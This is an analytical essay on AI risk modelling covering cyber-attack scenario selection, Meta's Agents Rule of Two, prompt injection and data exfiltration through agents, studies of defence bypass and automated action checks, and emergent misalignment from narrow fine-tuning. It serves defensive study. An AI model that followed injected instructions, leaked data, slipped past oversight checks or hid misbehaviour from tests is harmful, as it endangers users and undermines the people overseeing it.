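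Of the nine scenarios, fraud by amateurs showed the largest proportional increase in risk from the AI systems of late 2025. This gives some reason to reconsider weak attackers, and makes it less safe to exclude amateurs than most other attackers on the basis of their skill without AI. It does not show that amateurs could sabotage a power station, which needs very different skills, and Murray and colleagues found no consistent tendency for AI to help weaker attackers more than stronger ones.

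The paired scenarios test a milder version of the question, with mixed results. For ransomware, the estimated number of attackers who target large companies barely rose with AI, while the number who target small companies increased. For infrastructure, better AI drew more attackers to large facilities relative to small ones, but successful attacks grew less at large facilities than at small ones. Most of these estimates came from language models. On the one scenario that human experts also assessed, the models' estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower than the experts', so they may understate the effect.

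Murray and colleagues also meant to keep only scenarios where they expected AI to give attackers a noticeable advantage. In two of the nine, espionage and ransomware against large companies, the estimated risk was lower with late-2025 AI than without it. They suggest that clumsy tools might hinder skilled attackers, and that the language models gave narrower ranges than the baseline had, which pulled the averages down. The lower estimates may therefore partly reflect how the risk was estimated, so it would be premature to drop the two scenarios. In all nine, the estimates are higher for a hypothetical AI that can solve every task in the tests SaferAI used than for late-2025 AI.

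### The missing baseline

SaferAI's preference for familiar attacks is partly built into its arithmetic. It calculates the expected damage from a scenario in a year as

damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success.

It estimates these four quantities first for a world without AI, mostly from records of past attacks, and then for a world with it. The effect of AI can be expressed as a ratio of the two. For example, the increase in the volume of attacks is

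volume uplift = (attackers × attempts, with AI) / (attackers × attempts, without AI).

Suppose amateurs do not currently attack a certain kind of plant. With AI, they would make 50 attacks a year, each with a 2% chance of success and $10 million in damage if it succeeded. Expected damage would rise from nothing to $10 million a year, but the ratio would be undefined because its denominator is zero. Murray and colleagues recognise this problem and give the example of unskilled hackers attacking a uranium processing site. Analysts would instead have to justify absolute numbers for something that has never happened, which is much harder than judging whether an existing type of attack will double.

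Murray and colleagues distinguish this case from a wholly new kind of attack, which they say would need a different approach altogether. An analyst can name the amateur and the uranium site, which already appear in a list of attackers and targets, but has nothing to estimate for an attack that nobody has imagined.

People have imagined some novel attacks for which the dimensions have no value. The *Methodology* mentions an AI agent that attacks self-driving cars with an AI worm, a program that spreads by itself. The RAND scale grades human operations, so the 560 combinations include no attacker of this kind, and changing the selection rules would not add one. The analysts would have to add a sixth attacker, which would raise the total to 6 × 16 × 7 = 672 before they added any new targets or vectors.

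SaferAI acknowledges that its selection favours historically common scenarios, but argues that its estimates look only 12 months ahead and that novel scenarios probably make up a fairly small part of the risk over that period. This is reasonable for a short forecast, because criminals seldom abandon a profitable method quickly. But it depends on the share of novel attacks staying small, and SaferAI excluded the scenarios that could show otherwise. The papers appeared in December 2025, so the 12 months are nearly over, and the argument does not apply to anyone using the same nine scenarios in 2027. AI can also change a lot within a year. On Cybench, one of SaferAI's two tests of hacking skill, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 20% of the tasks in early 2025, while Claude 4.5 solved 60% later that year.

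Analysts can model a rare attack if they don't tie the model to annual frequencies. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2025) examines how AI might help people build destructive worms like WannaCry and NotPetya, which caused worldwide damage in 2017. It uses historical case studies and a pilot survey of experts and forecasters, and divides the risk into attackers' capability, their willingness and the resulting damage. Separating capability from willingness would also help with SaferAI's plausibility rule. The *Methodology* says amateurs typically will not attack well-guarded defence targets, while the companion paper says they generally cannot attack infrastructure. AI directly affects capability but may leave willingness unchanged.

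### Attacks without deployments

SaferAI's three dimensions describe the attack but not how a developer has deployed the AI that the attacker uses, so the 560 combinations don't cover the Code's entries on release strategy and human oversight. Murray and colleagues assume that every attacker has full use of the model's dangerous capabilities, either by getting around a hosted model's safeguards or by altering an open-weight model.

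This cautious assumption suits a forecast of what attackers could do. It is much less useful to a developer deciding how to release a model, because the estimated risk is the same whether the developer publishes the weights or keeps the model behind a strict filter. Murray and colleagues suggest multiplying the result by the probability that an attacker can get access to the capabilities. A single probability would be too crude, because a state agency can probably defeat safeguards that would stop an amateur. There should instead be a small table with a probability for each combination of attacker and access level.

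Combining every deployment configuration with every attack would be impractical. The illustrative field of AI deployments had 210 configurations left after exclusions, and crossing them with 560 attacks would give 117,600 cases. Many of these would differ only in ways that don't affect the harm. For example, if an attacker runs a downloaded model, the developer's logs of its own servers make no difference.

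Ze Shen Chin's *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes risks on seven dimensions, including intent, competency, linearity and reach, and then traces the steps from hazard to harm. SaferAI studies deliberate attacks, so it can infer intent from the attacker and the vector. Chin keeps intent as a separate dimension and also covers loss of control, where there may be no attacker to infer it from. Chin's dimensions describe a risk that somebody has already named. They could also generate new cases, since even two values on each would give 2⁷ = 128 profiles, but somebody would still have to turn an abstract profile into an event. The *Methodology* describes Chin's framework as qualitative and presents its own division into measurable steps as the main difference.

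The *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, uses three dimensions: the deployment environment, the source of the threat and the capability that enables the harm. Threat source corresponds roughly to SaferAI's attacker. SaferAI measures capability through test scores instead of treating it as a dimension, and its scheme has no counterpart to the deployment environment. The Chinese scheme is the better starting point for listing deployments, but "deployment environment" is too broad for a single row. Anyone using it would need to split it into access, tools, network reach and approval before counting combinations or checking which are possible.

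The *Methodology* also objects that the more exhaustive framework by Wisakanto and others produces a systematic but potentially overwhelming choice of scenarios, which is a real drawback. But SaferAI publishes its rules and its nine scenarios without explaining why it left out each of the other combinations, so a reader can't tell whether it rejected ransomware against a transport company as implausible, found it too similar to another scenario or never considered it.

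### Disputes at the 2026 workshop

In September 2026, Jackson and colleagues reported on a workshop where 22 experts discussed, among other questions, how many scenarios are enough. Several SaferAI researchers co-wrote the paper, so it is not an outside review of the method, but its account of the difficulties is frank. The participants found no objective criterion for a sufficient set of scenarios, even in cybersecurity, which has better records and established classifications. They suggested that many current methods leave out so many scenarios that the results are only a lower bound on the total risk. A lower bound can help to compare safeguards but cannot show that a model is safe enough to release.

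The sum of SaferAI's nine estimates may not even be a lower bound. Leaving out scenarios makes the total too low, but other simplifications can make it too high. SaferAI assumes that attackers have full access to AI and that defences do not improve in response. Some scenarios also overlap. In one, a criminal steals and sells passwords, and Murray and colleagues count the damage when a buyer uses them for ransomware. They may count some of that damage again in the ransomware scenarios. Each combination includes only one attacker, whereas real criminals often divide the work between several groups.

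The experts also disagreed about how detailed the questions should be. SaferAI found that cybersecurity specialists answer narrow questions more easily, such as how likely a given group is to complete one step of an attack. In a discussion below *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a commenter argued that asking experts directly for the total annual damage would be more accurate, because they could allow for things the detailed models omit, including new kinds of attack and the way that profitable attacks attract more criminals. SaferAI replied that experts asked such a broad question may each imagine different scenarios, but agreed that the method's biggest drawback is probably that it treats attackers and defenders as fixed. It hopes to use both approaches and compare the results. This would also help in choosing scenarios, because a direct estimate far above the total for the nine scenarios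 would suggest that the experts had other scenarios in mind.

Because the data are so poor, some of the workshop's participants doubted that more detail is justified and thought it could create a false impression of accuracy. Jackson and colleagues compare SaferAI's approach with one that avoids choosing individual attacks. This second approach uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables whose probabilities depend on one another, to judge whether AI-enabled cyberattacks have crossed a threshold that calls for government action. But a variable in the network that depends on five others, each with four values, needs probabilities for 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations, so analysts have to simplify here too, by cutting connections or merging values.

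Validation is harder still, because the catastrophes the models describe have not happened. To check its reviewers, SaferAI gave a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities, three of which it had falsified, and the expert objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the check involved one person and tested the probabilities rather than the choice of scenarios. As with Ritchey's method, a second group would have to work through the same combinations to show how much the result depends on who took part.

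The participants did not settle how often analysts should revise their models, but they generally agreed that a fixed calendar alone was not enough and that new evidence should prompt a revision, such as a much more capable AI model, a new kind of attack or a failed assumption. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from an industry body of AI developers, also calls for regular updates to threat models as attackers' methods and the balance between attack and defence change. Jackson and colleagues propose recording the assumptions behind each number and the evidence for them. Analysts could do the same for excluded scenarios. For amateurs and critical infrastructure, they would record that the exclusion depends on the attackers' lack of skill, and name the test result or incident that would bring the 28 combinations back.

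## The Agents Rule of Two and rules that involve three properties

Each exclusion so far has applied to a pair of values, such as amateur attackers and critical infrastructure. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) instead advises developers against a combination of three properties, although it allows any two of them together. An agent that works without supervision should have at most two of these properties in a single session:

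- **A, untrusted input:** the agent processes material that an outsider could have written.
- **B, sensitive access:** it can reach private data or sensitive systems.
- **C, outside effects:** it can change things or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three may still run, but a person must approve its actions or some other reliable check must validate them.

### Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta

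The rule is a response to prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in material an AI system will read. A language model receives its user's request and the material it is working on as one sequence of text, and cannot reliably tell which parts it should obey. If a user asks for a summary of a web page, the model may also follow an instruction the page's author put there. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) calls this "attribution confusion". *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) uses the term "indirect prompt injection" when the instructions arrive in a web page, email, document or database record.

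The programmer Simon Willison, one of the people who coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, named it after SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs text that a program should have treated as data. He distinguishes it from jailbreaking, where users try to make a model break its developer's rules. A developer who confuses the two may think the worst outcome is an embarrassing reply, but a prompt injection can harm the user.

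*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) warned against combining private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An attacker who wants to steal data through an agent needs all three, because untrusted content can carry the attacker's instructions, private data is the target, and external communication gets the data out. Meta names the trifecta as an inspiration for its rule, along with a similarly named policy for the Chromium browser. Meta extended private data to include sensitive systems, and external communication to include any change of state, so the rule also covers damage such as deleted files and unwanted payments. *New prompt injection papers* (Willison, 2025) welcomed the extension because the trifecta had covered only data theft.

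Meta's main example is an assistant that reads incoming email, searches the user's inbox and sends replies, so a spam message could cause it to forward private correspondence. The developer can remove any one of the three properties. The assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, work in a test environment with no private data, or send messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft.

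### The eight combinations

Three yes-or-no properties give 2³ = 8 combinations. The rule excludes one of them for unsupervised agents and leaves seven.

| Properties | Ordinary example | Without supervision |
|---|---|---|
| None | A grammar tutor that uses a fixed textbook | Allowed |
| A | A program that summarises product reviews pasted into it | Allowed |
| B | An assistant that answers a manager's questions about internal accounts | Allowed |
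| C | An agent that puts the cook's menu on a canteen screen | Allowed |
| A and B | An assistant that summarises an inbox but cannot send or delete anything | Allowed |
| A and C | A web research agent in an isolated browser with no saved logins | Allowed |
| B and C | A coding agent on internal systems that reads only material by trusted staff | Allowed |
| A, B and C | An assistant that reads all incoming mail, searches the inbox and sends replies | Excluded |

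Human approval can make it unclear which properties an agent has. Meta's travel assistant appears to have all three, since it searches the web (A), knows the user's private details (B) and makes bookings (C). Meta classifies it as having only A and B, because the user confirms every booking and the assistant can visit only addresses from trusted sources. But the rule also allows agents to have all three properties under supervision, so two analysts could label the same assistant differently. A separate row for supervision in a table of configurations avoids this ambiguity.

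With supervision as a fourth yes-or-no property, there are 16 combinations. The rule excludes only the one with A, B and C but no supervision, which leaves 15.

### Why a check on pairs cannot express the rule

Cross-consistency assessment judges values two at a time, so it cannot narrow the eight combinations to the seven that the rule allows. The three properties form three pairs of dimensions with four pairs of values each, or 12 value pairs in total. Each of the 12 occurs in at least one allowed combination, so an analyst who judges them correctly will mark them all as possible, and all eight combinations will remain.

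An analyst could still remove the eighth combination by excluding the pair "untrusted input" (A) and "sensitive access" (B). This would also remove the inbox summariser, which the rule allows because it has no outside effects, and leave six combinations. Excluding A with C would remove the web research agent instead, and excluding B with C would remove the internal coding agent. Excluding all three pairs would leave four combinations, none with more than one property.

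One repair is to merge sensitive access and outside effects into a single dimension with four values: neither, access only, effects only, and both. The analyst can then mark "untrusted input" as incompatible with "both", which removes only the combination of all three properties. This saves no work in a field this small, because each pair of values is already a whole configuration. In a larger field, the same mark would remove every configuration that contains all three properties.

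Merging two yes-or-no properties doesn't add any pairs with other dimensions, because the properties have four values in total both before and after the merge. Merging larger dimensions does add pairs, since two dimensions of four values each have eight values in total but become one dimension of 16. The main difficulty is overlapping rules. If one rule links A, B and C, another links C, D and E, and a third links E, F and A, the analyst may end up merging most of the table. A dimension that merges ten yes-or-no properties has 1,024 values, so the analyst would again have to read the full list of combinations.

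### Feature models and solvers

Software engineers can write such rules more generally in a feature model, which describes a family of related products, such as the versions of a program that a company sells to different customers. Its main part is a tree of features. Some are mandatory, some are optional, and others belong to a group from which the engineer must choose exactly one or at least one. The model can also include constraints between different branches of the tree. In the simplest constraints, one feature requires or excludes another, but a constraint can be any logical formula over any number of features.

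In a feature model of an AI agent, access could be a group with exactly one choice: internal, hosted or open weights. Untrusted input, sensitive access, outside effects and supervision (S) could be optional features. The Rule of Two would then be one constraint:

(A ∧ B ∧ C) → S.

In words, an agent with A, B and C must also have S. The same rule can be written as a list of alternatives, at least one of which must hold:

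¬A ∨ ¬B ∨ ¬C ∨ S.

A satisfiability solver, or SAT solver, is a program that finds a set of true and false values that makes such formulas true, or proves that none exists. To list every permitted configuration, the analyst runs the solver to get one solution, adds a constraint that excludes it, and repeats until no solutions remain. For the four optional features alone, the solver would return 15 solutions.

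In a large field, the analyst seldom needs to list every configuration. The analyst can instead fix a few values and have a solver check whether any permitted configuration contains them. For example, a search for an unsupervised agent with sensitive access and outside effects would return a configuration without untrusted input. The solver can also find values that no permitted configuration contains, usually because somebody wrote a constraint incorrectly. A modern solver can easily handle a few dozen yes-or-no features, although such searches can in principle take impossibly long.

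The rule can be applied to the larger illustrative field of AI deployments, which had 210 configurations after exclusions. The field has no row for sensitive access, and adding one doubles the total to 420. Untrusted material is assumed, for simplicity, to arrive only from the open internet. An agent that can reach the open internet has both A and C, because even a request for a web page can carry data out. The rule therefore excludes the 20 configurations that combine open internet, sensitive access and no approval, leaving 400. If a person sees only the actions that a filter picks out, and the filter is not reliable enough to count as supervision, the rule excludes another 20.

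A solver only applies the rules it receives, so a person still has to decide whether a partly reliable filter counts as supervision and whether documents from customers count as untrusted input.

### Properties that change during a session

Meta applies the limit within a session and allows an agent to switch combinations partway through. An agent might first browse the web without access to anything private, then lose its ability to communicate externally and gain access to internal systems. It has A and C in the first phase and A and B in the second. It still has A because any hidden instruction from the web remains in the model's context. The switch must be one-way, since an agent that regained its outside connection could send out data from those systems.

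A table with one row per agent would record all three properties for this session, although the agent never has all three at once. A table with one row per phase would be accurate, but the analyst would have to add a separate rule for which phase may follow which, because feature models usually describe a single state.

Starting a new session removes earlier untrusted text only if nothing carries over. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) lists persistent memory among the things to test, because a harmful influence can last across tasks or users. If an agent saves notes from a web page and reads them the next day, it is still reading untrusted input, even if it no longer has web access.

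### Dangerous combinations of two properties

The original diagram of the rule marked each combination of two properties as "safe". Willison objected that an agent with untrusted input and the ability to change things can do harm even without private data. He added that an exception for this pair would spoil the simplicity of the rule.

Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that sensitive access covers any sensitive system, not only private ones. An agent without this access can change things and communicate freely, but it can't do so with systems that matter to its user's security. It might work in a tight sandbox, for example. Meta also replaced "safe" with "lower risk" in the diagram.

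The reply answers the objection, but it makes the rule depend heavily on what counts as sensitive. Consider an agent that reads public comments and posts answers from a shop's social media account. If the account is sensitive, the agent has all three properties and needs supervision. If it is not, the agent has only two, but an outsider could still make it insult customers. An analyst who defines sensitive systems as those where a change could do serious harm will find little serious harm in the combination of A and C, because the definition counts the seriously harmful cases as having all three properties.

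The other two pairs can also cause harm. An assistant with untrusted input and private data but no outside effects can give its user a false answer, and the user may act on it. Meta treats such misinformation as a less serious consequence. That seems too confident for an assistant that advises on medicines or large payments. An internal coding agent with sensitive access and outside effects can delete a production database by mistake, with no attacker involved. Meta says the rule does not cover agent mistakes, hallucinations or excessive privileges, and presents it as a supplement to ordinary security principles such as giving each program only the access it needs.

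OpenAI's guide takes a graded approach that also covers mistakes. The assessor identifies the most consequential outcome an agent can produce before another independent decision is required. In the guide's example, an invoice-processing agent notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The vendor and the amount may be permitted, but nobody authorised the agent to enter into a contract. Counting the three properties would not reveal this problem.

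A property can also be harder to remove than a yes-or-no table suggests. A trusted friend may forward a message that someone else wrote, so an email assistant that reads only mail from friends still has some untrusted input. OpenAI points out that requiring approval for outgoing messages does not undo the agent's reading of sensitive records or prevent disclosure by another permitted route.

### How well defences hold

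The rule would be unnecessary if models could reliably recognise and refuse injected instructions. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaking, letting attackers adapt to each defence over repeated attempts. The researchers included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Willison reports that automated attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers had reported success rates near zero for the majority. Human participants in a 500-person competition defeated all 12 defences.

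These results count strongly against relying on defences that somebody has tested only with a fixed set of attacks. Repeated attempts matter because an attacker needs to succeed only once. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

Later defences have done better. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an automated check that reviews a coding agent's actions and blocks risky ones. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test it on 72 injection scenarios, ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models. Even without the check, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was 0.09%, so most of the resistance came from the models themselves. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 5.83% of the time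 with its own automatic review and 19.03% of the time with full access.

A result of zero does not rule out a small failure rate. If the 720 attempts were independent, the result would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4%, at 95% confidence. Ten attempts at the same scenario are probably not independent, however, and with only 72 independent trials the limit would be about 4%. The attacks had also been optimised against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so the test did not measure how the newer models resist an attacker who adapts to them.

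Willison (2026) responded to Anthropic's announcement in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, calling for more independent confirmation. Later that month, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) reported a security researcher's claim of an attack with an 80% success rate against the automated check. The model did not follow hidden instructions, so the attack was not a classic prompt injection and does not contradict Anthropic's result. But it suggests that resistance to injection is not enough to make an unsupervised agent secure.

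Researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH tested adaptive attackers, who keep revising their attempts, on smaller models retrained to resist injections. According to Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026), ordinary attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average. Adaptive attackers succeeded in up to 10% of 40 cases chosen because an unprotected model had already failed them, so 10% is not an estimate for everyday use. Training on a larger collection of successful attacks produced a weaker defence in three of four comparisons, probably because many of the attacks were variations on a few ideas.

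The rule makes an exception for supervised agents, but human supervisors may approve dangerous commands. In an Anthropic experiment, 1,053 paid testers used a coding agent, and each saw one clearly dangerous command among the requests for approval. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it, while an automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Using both the testers and the check would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), only six more than the check alone.

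Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers were not working on their own projects, where they might have been more careful. The test also covered dangerous commands in general, not specifically those caused by injections. Still, the result is a good reason not to rely on a person who clicks "approve" all day for supervision. Meta warns that users may confirm actions blindly, and it is researching automated oversight to address this. By Anthropic's figures, automated oversight is much better than routine human approval, but it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands.

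Restricting a property does not depend on anyone recognising an attack. In June 2026, OpenAI began offering Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, which limits outgoing network requests that could carry private data to an attacker. OpenAI states that injections can still enter the conversation and affect the answers. Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, welcomed the mode because its limits do not rely on an AI system's judgement, which an attacker might also influence. Of the three properties, he considers the ability to send data out the easiest to restrict without making an agent much less useful.

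### Advice about design

The excluded combination is possible. In June 2025, Willison named 17 products and features, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft Copilot, that researchers had reported as vulnerable to this kind of data theft. The companies fixed most of the problems quickly, usually by blocking the way data could leave. Users can also create the combination themselves by connecting tools from different suppliers, even if each supplier considers its own tool acceptable.

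The Rule of Two is therefore a normative constraint, meaning it is advice about what people should build. A threat modeller should flag the excluded combination but keep it in the table, as with the company rule on the open internet.

Meta recommends the limit only until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, but it gives no test for deciding when a defence has met that condition. A reasonable test would let independent attackers adapt to the defence over many attempts and report how often they succeed. Some developers might stop following the rule before defences are that reliable because, as Meta acknowledges, it fits some sought-after uses poorly, such as background work where human approval would be disruptive.

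*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* proposes a narrower restriction that might suit some of these uses. Sensitive data is marked when the agent reads it, and any action that would send marked data to an unauthorised destination is blocked. An agent could then have all three properties and still send ordinary messages. The restriction applies to each movement of data, so a table of configurations could record only whether the tracking is in place. The restriction would not prevent an injected instruction from deleting a file, because deletion doesn't send data anywhere.

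## Which traits a trained model can combine

A developer can remove any of the three properties in the Rule of Two, for example by disconnecting a mailbox or blocking outgoing requests. There is no equivalent way to remove traits of the model itself, such as its knowledge of chemistry or its tendency to flatter users. These traits still belong in a threat model, because an unsupervised coding agent is much more dangerous if the model is good at breaking into computers. Once an analyst adds rows for them, somebody has to decide which traits can occur together.

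It is fairly easy to tell what conventional software can do, because programmers add its functions one at a time. A spreadsheet cannot send email until somebody writes the code for it, and anyone who reads the code can check. Developers instead train a language model to predict text, and it acquires many abilities at once without anyone programming each one. The research organisation Epoch AI notes in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* that early language models trained on loosely selected web pages beat specialised programs at many language tasks. Training also gives a model dispositions, or tendencies to behave in certain ways. The trained model is a file of numbers with no list of functions, so developers have to test it to find out what it does.

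### Conceivable, trainable and chosen

Somebody who calls a combination of traits impossible may mean that it contradicts itself, that current training methods can't produce it, or only that no developer would want it. For example, there is no contradiction in a model that writes excellent software but knows no biology. Whether training can produce such a model is an empirical question, which a developer could investigate by leaving biology out of the training data. Most developers have little reason to try, since their customers want one model for many purposes, but a government could order one at any time.

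A contradiction is the only one of these obstacles that is permanent. A new training method can make it possible to train a combination that was judged untrainable, and a single customer can give developers a reason to build one they were not expected to build.

Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that an agent's intelligence, whether low or high, places almost no limit in principle on its final goals, meaning the things it pursues for their own sake. He calls this the orthogonality thesis. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. Such skill can serve any goal, so a superintelligent system might devote itself to counting the grains of sand on an island. He allows a few exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory for complicated goals, and an intelligent system that urgently wants to become stupid might not remain intelligent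 for long.

One objection is that a sufficiently intelligent agent would understand what is morally right and be motivated by it. If so, many combinations of high intelligence and terrible goals would be impossible. Bostrom replies that an agent could plan superbly and still lack whatever faculty it takes to grasp moral facts. This reply works for his narrow definition of intelligence, but it leaves open whether any real training process would produce the planning ability without the moral faculty.

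In a morphological field, the orthogonality thesis means that almost no formal constraints link intelligence and final goals. It does not establish which combinations training will produce or how often. Bostrom acknowledges this in a footnote that distinguishes what is logically possible from what is easy in practice. Elsewhere in the paper, he suggests that an AI with a simple goal, such as counting sand, would be easier to create than one with human-like values. This is an engineering prediction, made a decade before ChatGPT, and it needs separate evidence.

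### Scores that rise together

Some of that evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Epoch AI compared how benchmarks for mathematics, coding, reasoning and other skills rank the same models. The median rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks was 0.73, where 1 means that two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated. Epoch AI also calculated separate medians for pairs from the same category and pairs from different categories. One was 0.68 and the other 0.79, but the write-up contradicts itself on which was which. The gap is modest either way, so a model that ranks high in mathematics usually ranks high in coding too.

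There are still many exceptions. If the scores on two benchmarks follow a bell curve, the chance that two randomly chosen models swap places between them is

½ − arcsin(ρ)/π,

where ρ is the ordinary correlation. A rank correlation of 0.73 corresponds to a ρ of about 0.75, which gives a chance of about 23%. An analyst who ruled out "better at coding but worse at mathematics" would therefore be wrong for nearly a quarter of such pairs of models.

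A second analysis by Epoch AI used principal component analysis, which first finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for the most variation. That sum accounted for about half the variation and gave every benchmark a positive weight. Epoch AI calls it "general capability". Its capabilities index, which combines 39 benchmarks, also predicts models' individual scores well. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method behind the index, which places model ability and benchmark difficulty on a single scale. The method assumes that one scale is enough, but it would have left large errors if the benchmarks had been unrelated.

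These results count against the idea that a model's abilities are isolated from one another, but they are weaker evidence that the abilities cannot be separated. Some pairs of benchmarks had only five models in common. Newer models trained with more computing power also do better on nearly every test, which raises all the correlations. Epoch AI's component analysis filled in missing scores from those of similar models, which may make the pattern look tidier than it is.

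Developers' choices could produce the same pattern. Epoch AI contrasts a "deep" explanation, in which one underlying ability improves performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, with a "contingent" one, in which developers work on many separate abilities because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both cases, but a developer could leave out a dangerous ability much more easily if the contingent explanation is right.

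Epoch AI finds slight support for the contingent explanation in a second, smaller component. Models that score high on it are good at working through tasks with tools but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The component is called "Claudiness" because the top five models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Epoch AI connects this pattern with Anthropic's focus on coding agents. The component was only borderline significant, so it is weak evidence by itself.

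Abilities can also improve together but remain at very different levels. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of task that a model can complete about half the time. METR (2026) reports that this length was 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software and research work, partly because models perceived the screen poorly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents succeeded without help in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but in only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for users.

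In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, including the two at the top of its capabilities index. An analyst can therefore expect a model with a high overall score to be strong in many areas, but can't rule out a serious weakness in one of them.

### Knowledge left out of training

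Benchmark scores are weak evidence of whether traits can be separated, because developers mostly wanted the tested models to be good at everything. Trying to build a model that lacks something is a better test. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien and colleagues, 2025) did this with open-weights models by filtering selected hazardous knowledge out of the data for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. It presents the resulting gap in knowledge as a safeguard that resists tampering.

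Whether a model lacks knowledge or only refuses to use it matters most when the weights are open, because anyone who downloads them can retrain the model to drop its refusals. If the knowledge was never there, removing the refusals gains an attacker much less, and the attacker still has to find the missing material and train the model on it.

The approach is consistent with the benchmark evidence if general skills tend to occur together but knowledge of particular facts can vary independently. A person can be an excellent scientist and know nothing about one family of viruses. Filtering could produce a similar profile in a model, so the field should keep the combination of "strong at science in general" and "ignorant of a selected hazard".

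A filter covers only the topics somebody chose in advance, so it misses hazards that nobody thought of. A capable model may also work out some of the missing facts from the ones it has, which becomes more of a concern as models improve. Filtering makes a model resistant to tampering, but a person with the weights, the missing texts and enough computing power can still continue the training.

Deployment can also undo the filtering. A model may have no hazardous knowledge in its weights and still process a hazardous document that a search tool finds or a user pastes in. The filtered model is therefore safest without tools and less safe when connected to the open internet. A threat model needs one row for knowledge in the weights and another for information the model can look up, because the first row alone doesn't describe the system that people use.

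Filtering facts out of training data also provides little evidence about whether filtering can remove dispositions. Developers can identify many texts about dangerous viruses by their subject, but no obvious set of documents teaches a model to deceive. A model that had never read about deception might also be bad at recognising it.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Research on fine-tuning suggests that a model's dispositions may not vary independently. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that training a model on a narrow task could change its behaviour broadly, an effect they called emergent misalignment. A company might retrain a model for one purpose and find that it now gives harmful answers to unrelated questions.

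Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, studied why emergent misalignment is broad but affects some questions much more than others. They first tried to avoid it by varying the learning schedule, which controls how strongly the model changes at each stage of training, hoping the model would find a different solution to the same narrow task. None of the resulting models clearly learned the task equally well while behaving better elsewhere.

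They then looked for the causes of the unevenness. A model's activations are the numbers it computes internally as it processes a prompt. The activations for a test question before any narrow training helped to predict how well aligned the model's answers to that question would be after the training. So which behaviours go wrong seems to depend partly on the model the company starts with.

Finally, the researchers compared how activations changed on the training prompts and on the unrelated test questions, and found moderate to high overlap. This would make sense if the narrow training altered something that the model also uses for other questions, though the overlap doesn't prove that the shared change causes the bad answers.

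A threat modeller might list behaviour on a company's specialised task and behaviour in general conversation in separate rows, as if they were independent. A programmer could make them independent in conventional software, but in a trained model, changing the first may also change the second. After any fine-tuning, the company should therefore repeat its general safety tests as well as test the new task.

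However, the evidence doesn't justify an X on "misbehaves on one task, normal elsewhere". The effect is uneven, so some behaviour survives the training mostly intact. The few learning schedules tested are also a small sample of the methods someone could try. Someone who wanted to confine the bad behaviour so that ordinary tests would miss it would have reason to try much harder than researchers studying the effect.

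### A measured ability as a lower bound

Whether a trait belongs in the table at all usually depends on a test. A test shows what a model did with particular instructions, tools and limits on its effort. If S(e) is the success rate with set-up e, then the best that anyone can get from the same weights is the highest S(e) over all possible set-ups. This can't be lower than the score for the set-up e₀ that somebody happened to test:

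maxₑ S(e) ≥ S(e₀).

Evaluators try to narrow the gap. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that staff run a model on a small set of practice tasks before the main test. They use these to choose a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and manages its steps, and to fix failures unrelated to ability.

The choice of software can still matter. METR (2026) compared its old and new evaluation software on the same tasks. OpenAI's o3 succeeded half the time on 94-minute tasks with the old software and on 78-minute tasks with the new. For GPT-4o, the task lengths were 9.2 and 6.0 minutes. Both models scored significantly higher with the old software, but on a larger set of tasks their results were nearly the same with either. Evaluators had also set up both systems for similar purposes, so the comparison can't show how much thousands of users might improve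 a model's results over several years.

Users can make a model considerably more capable without changing its weights, by writing better prompts, connecting a search engine or having several copies check one another's work. They may also train it further. When a better technique appears, the developer can test the model again. If the result is worrying, the developer can restrict access to a hosted model but not to one whose weights have been released.

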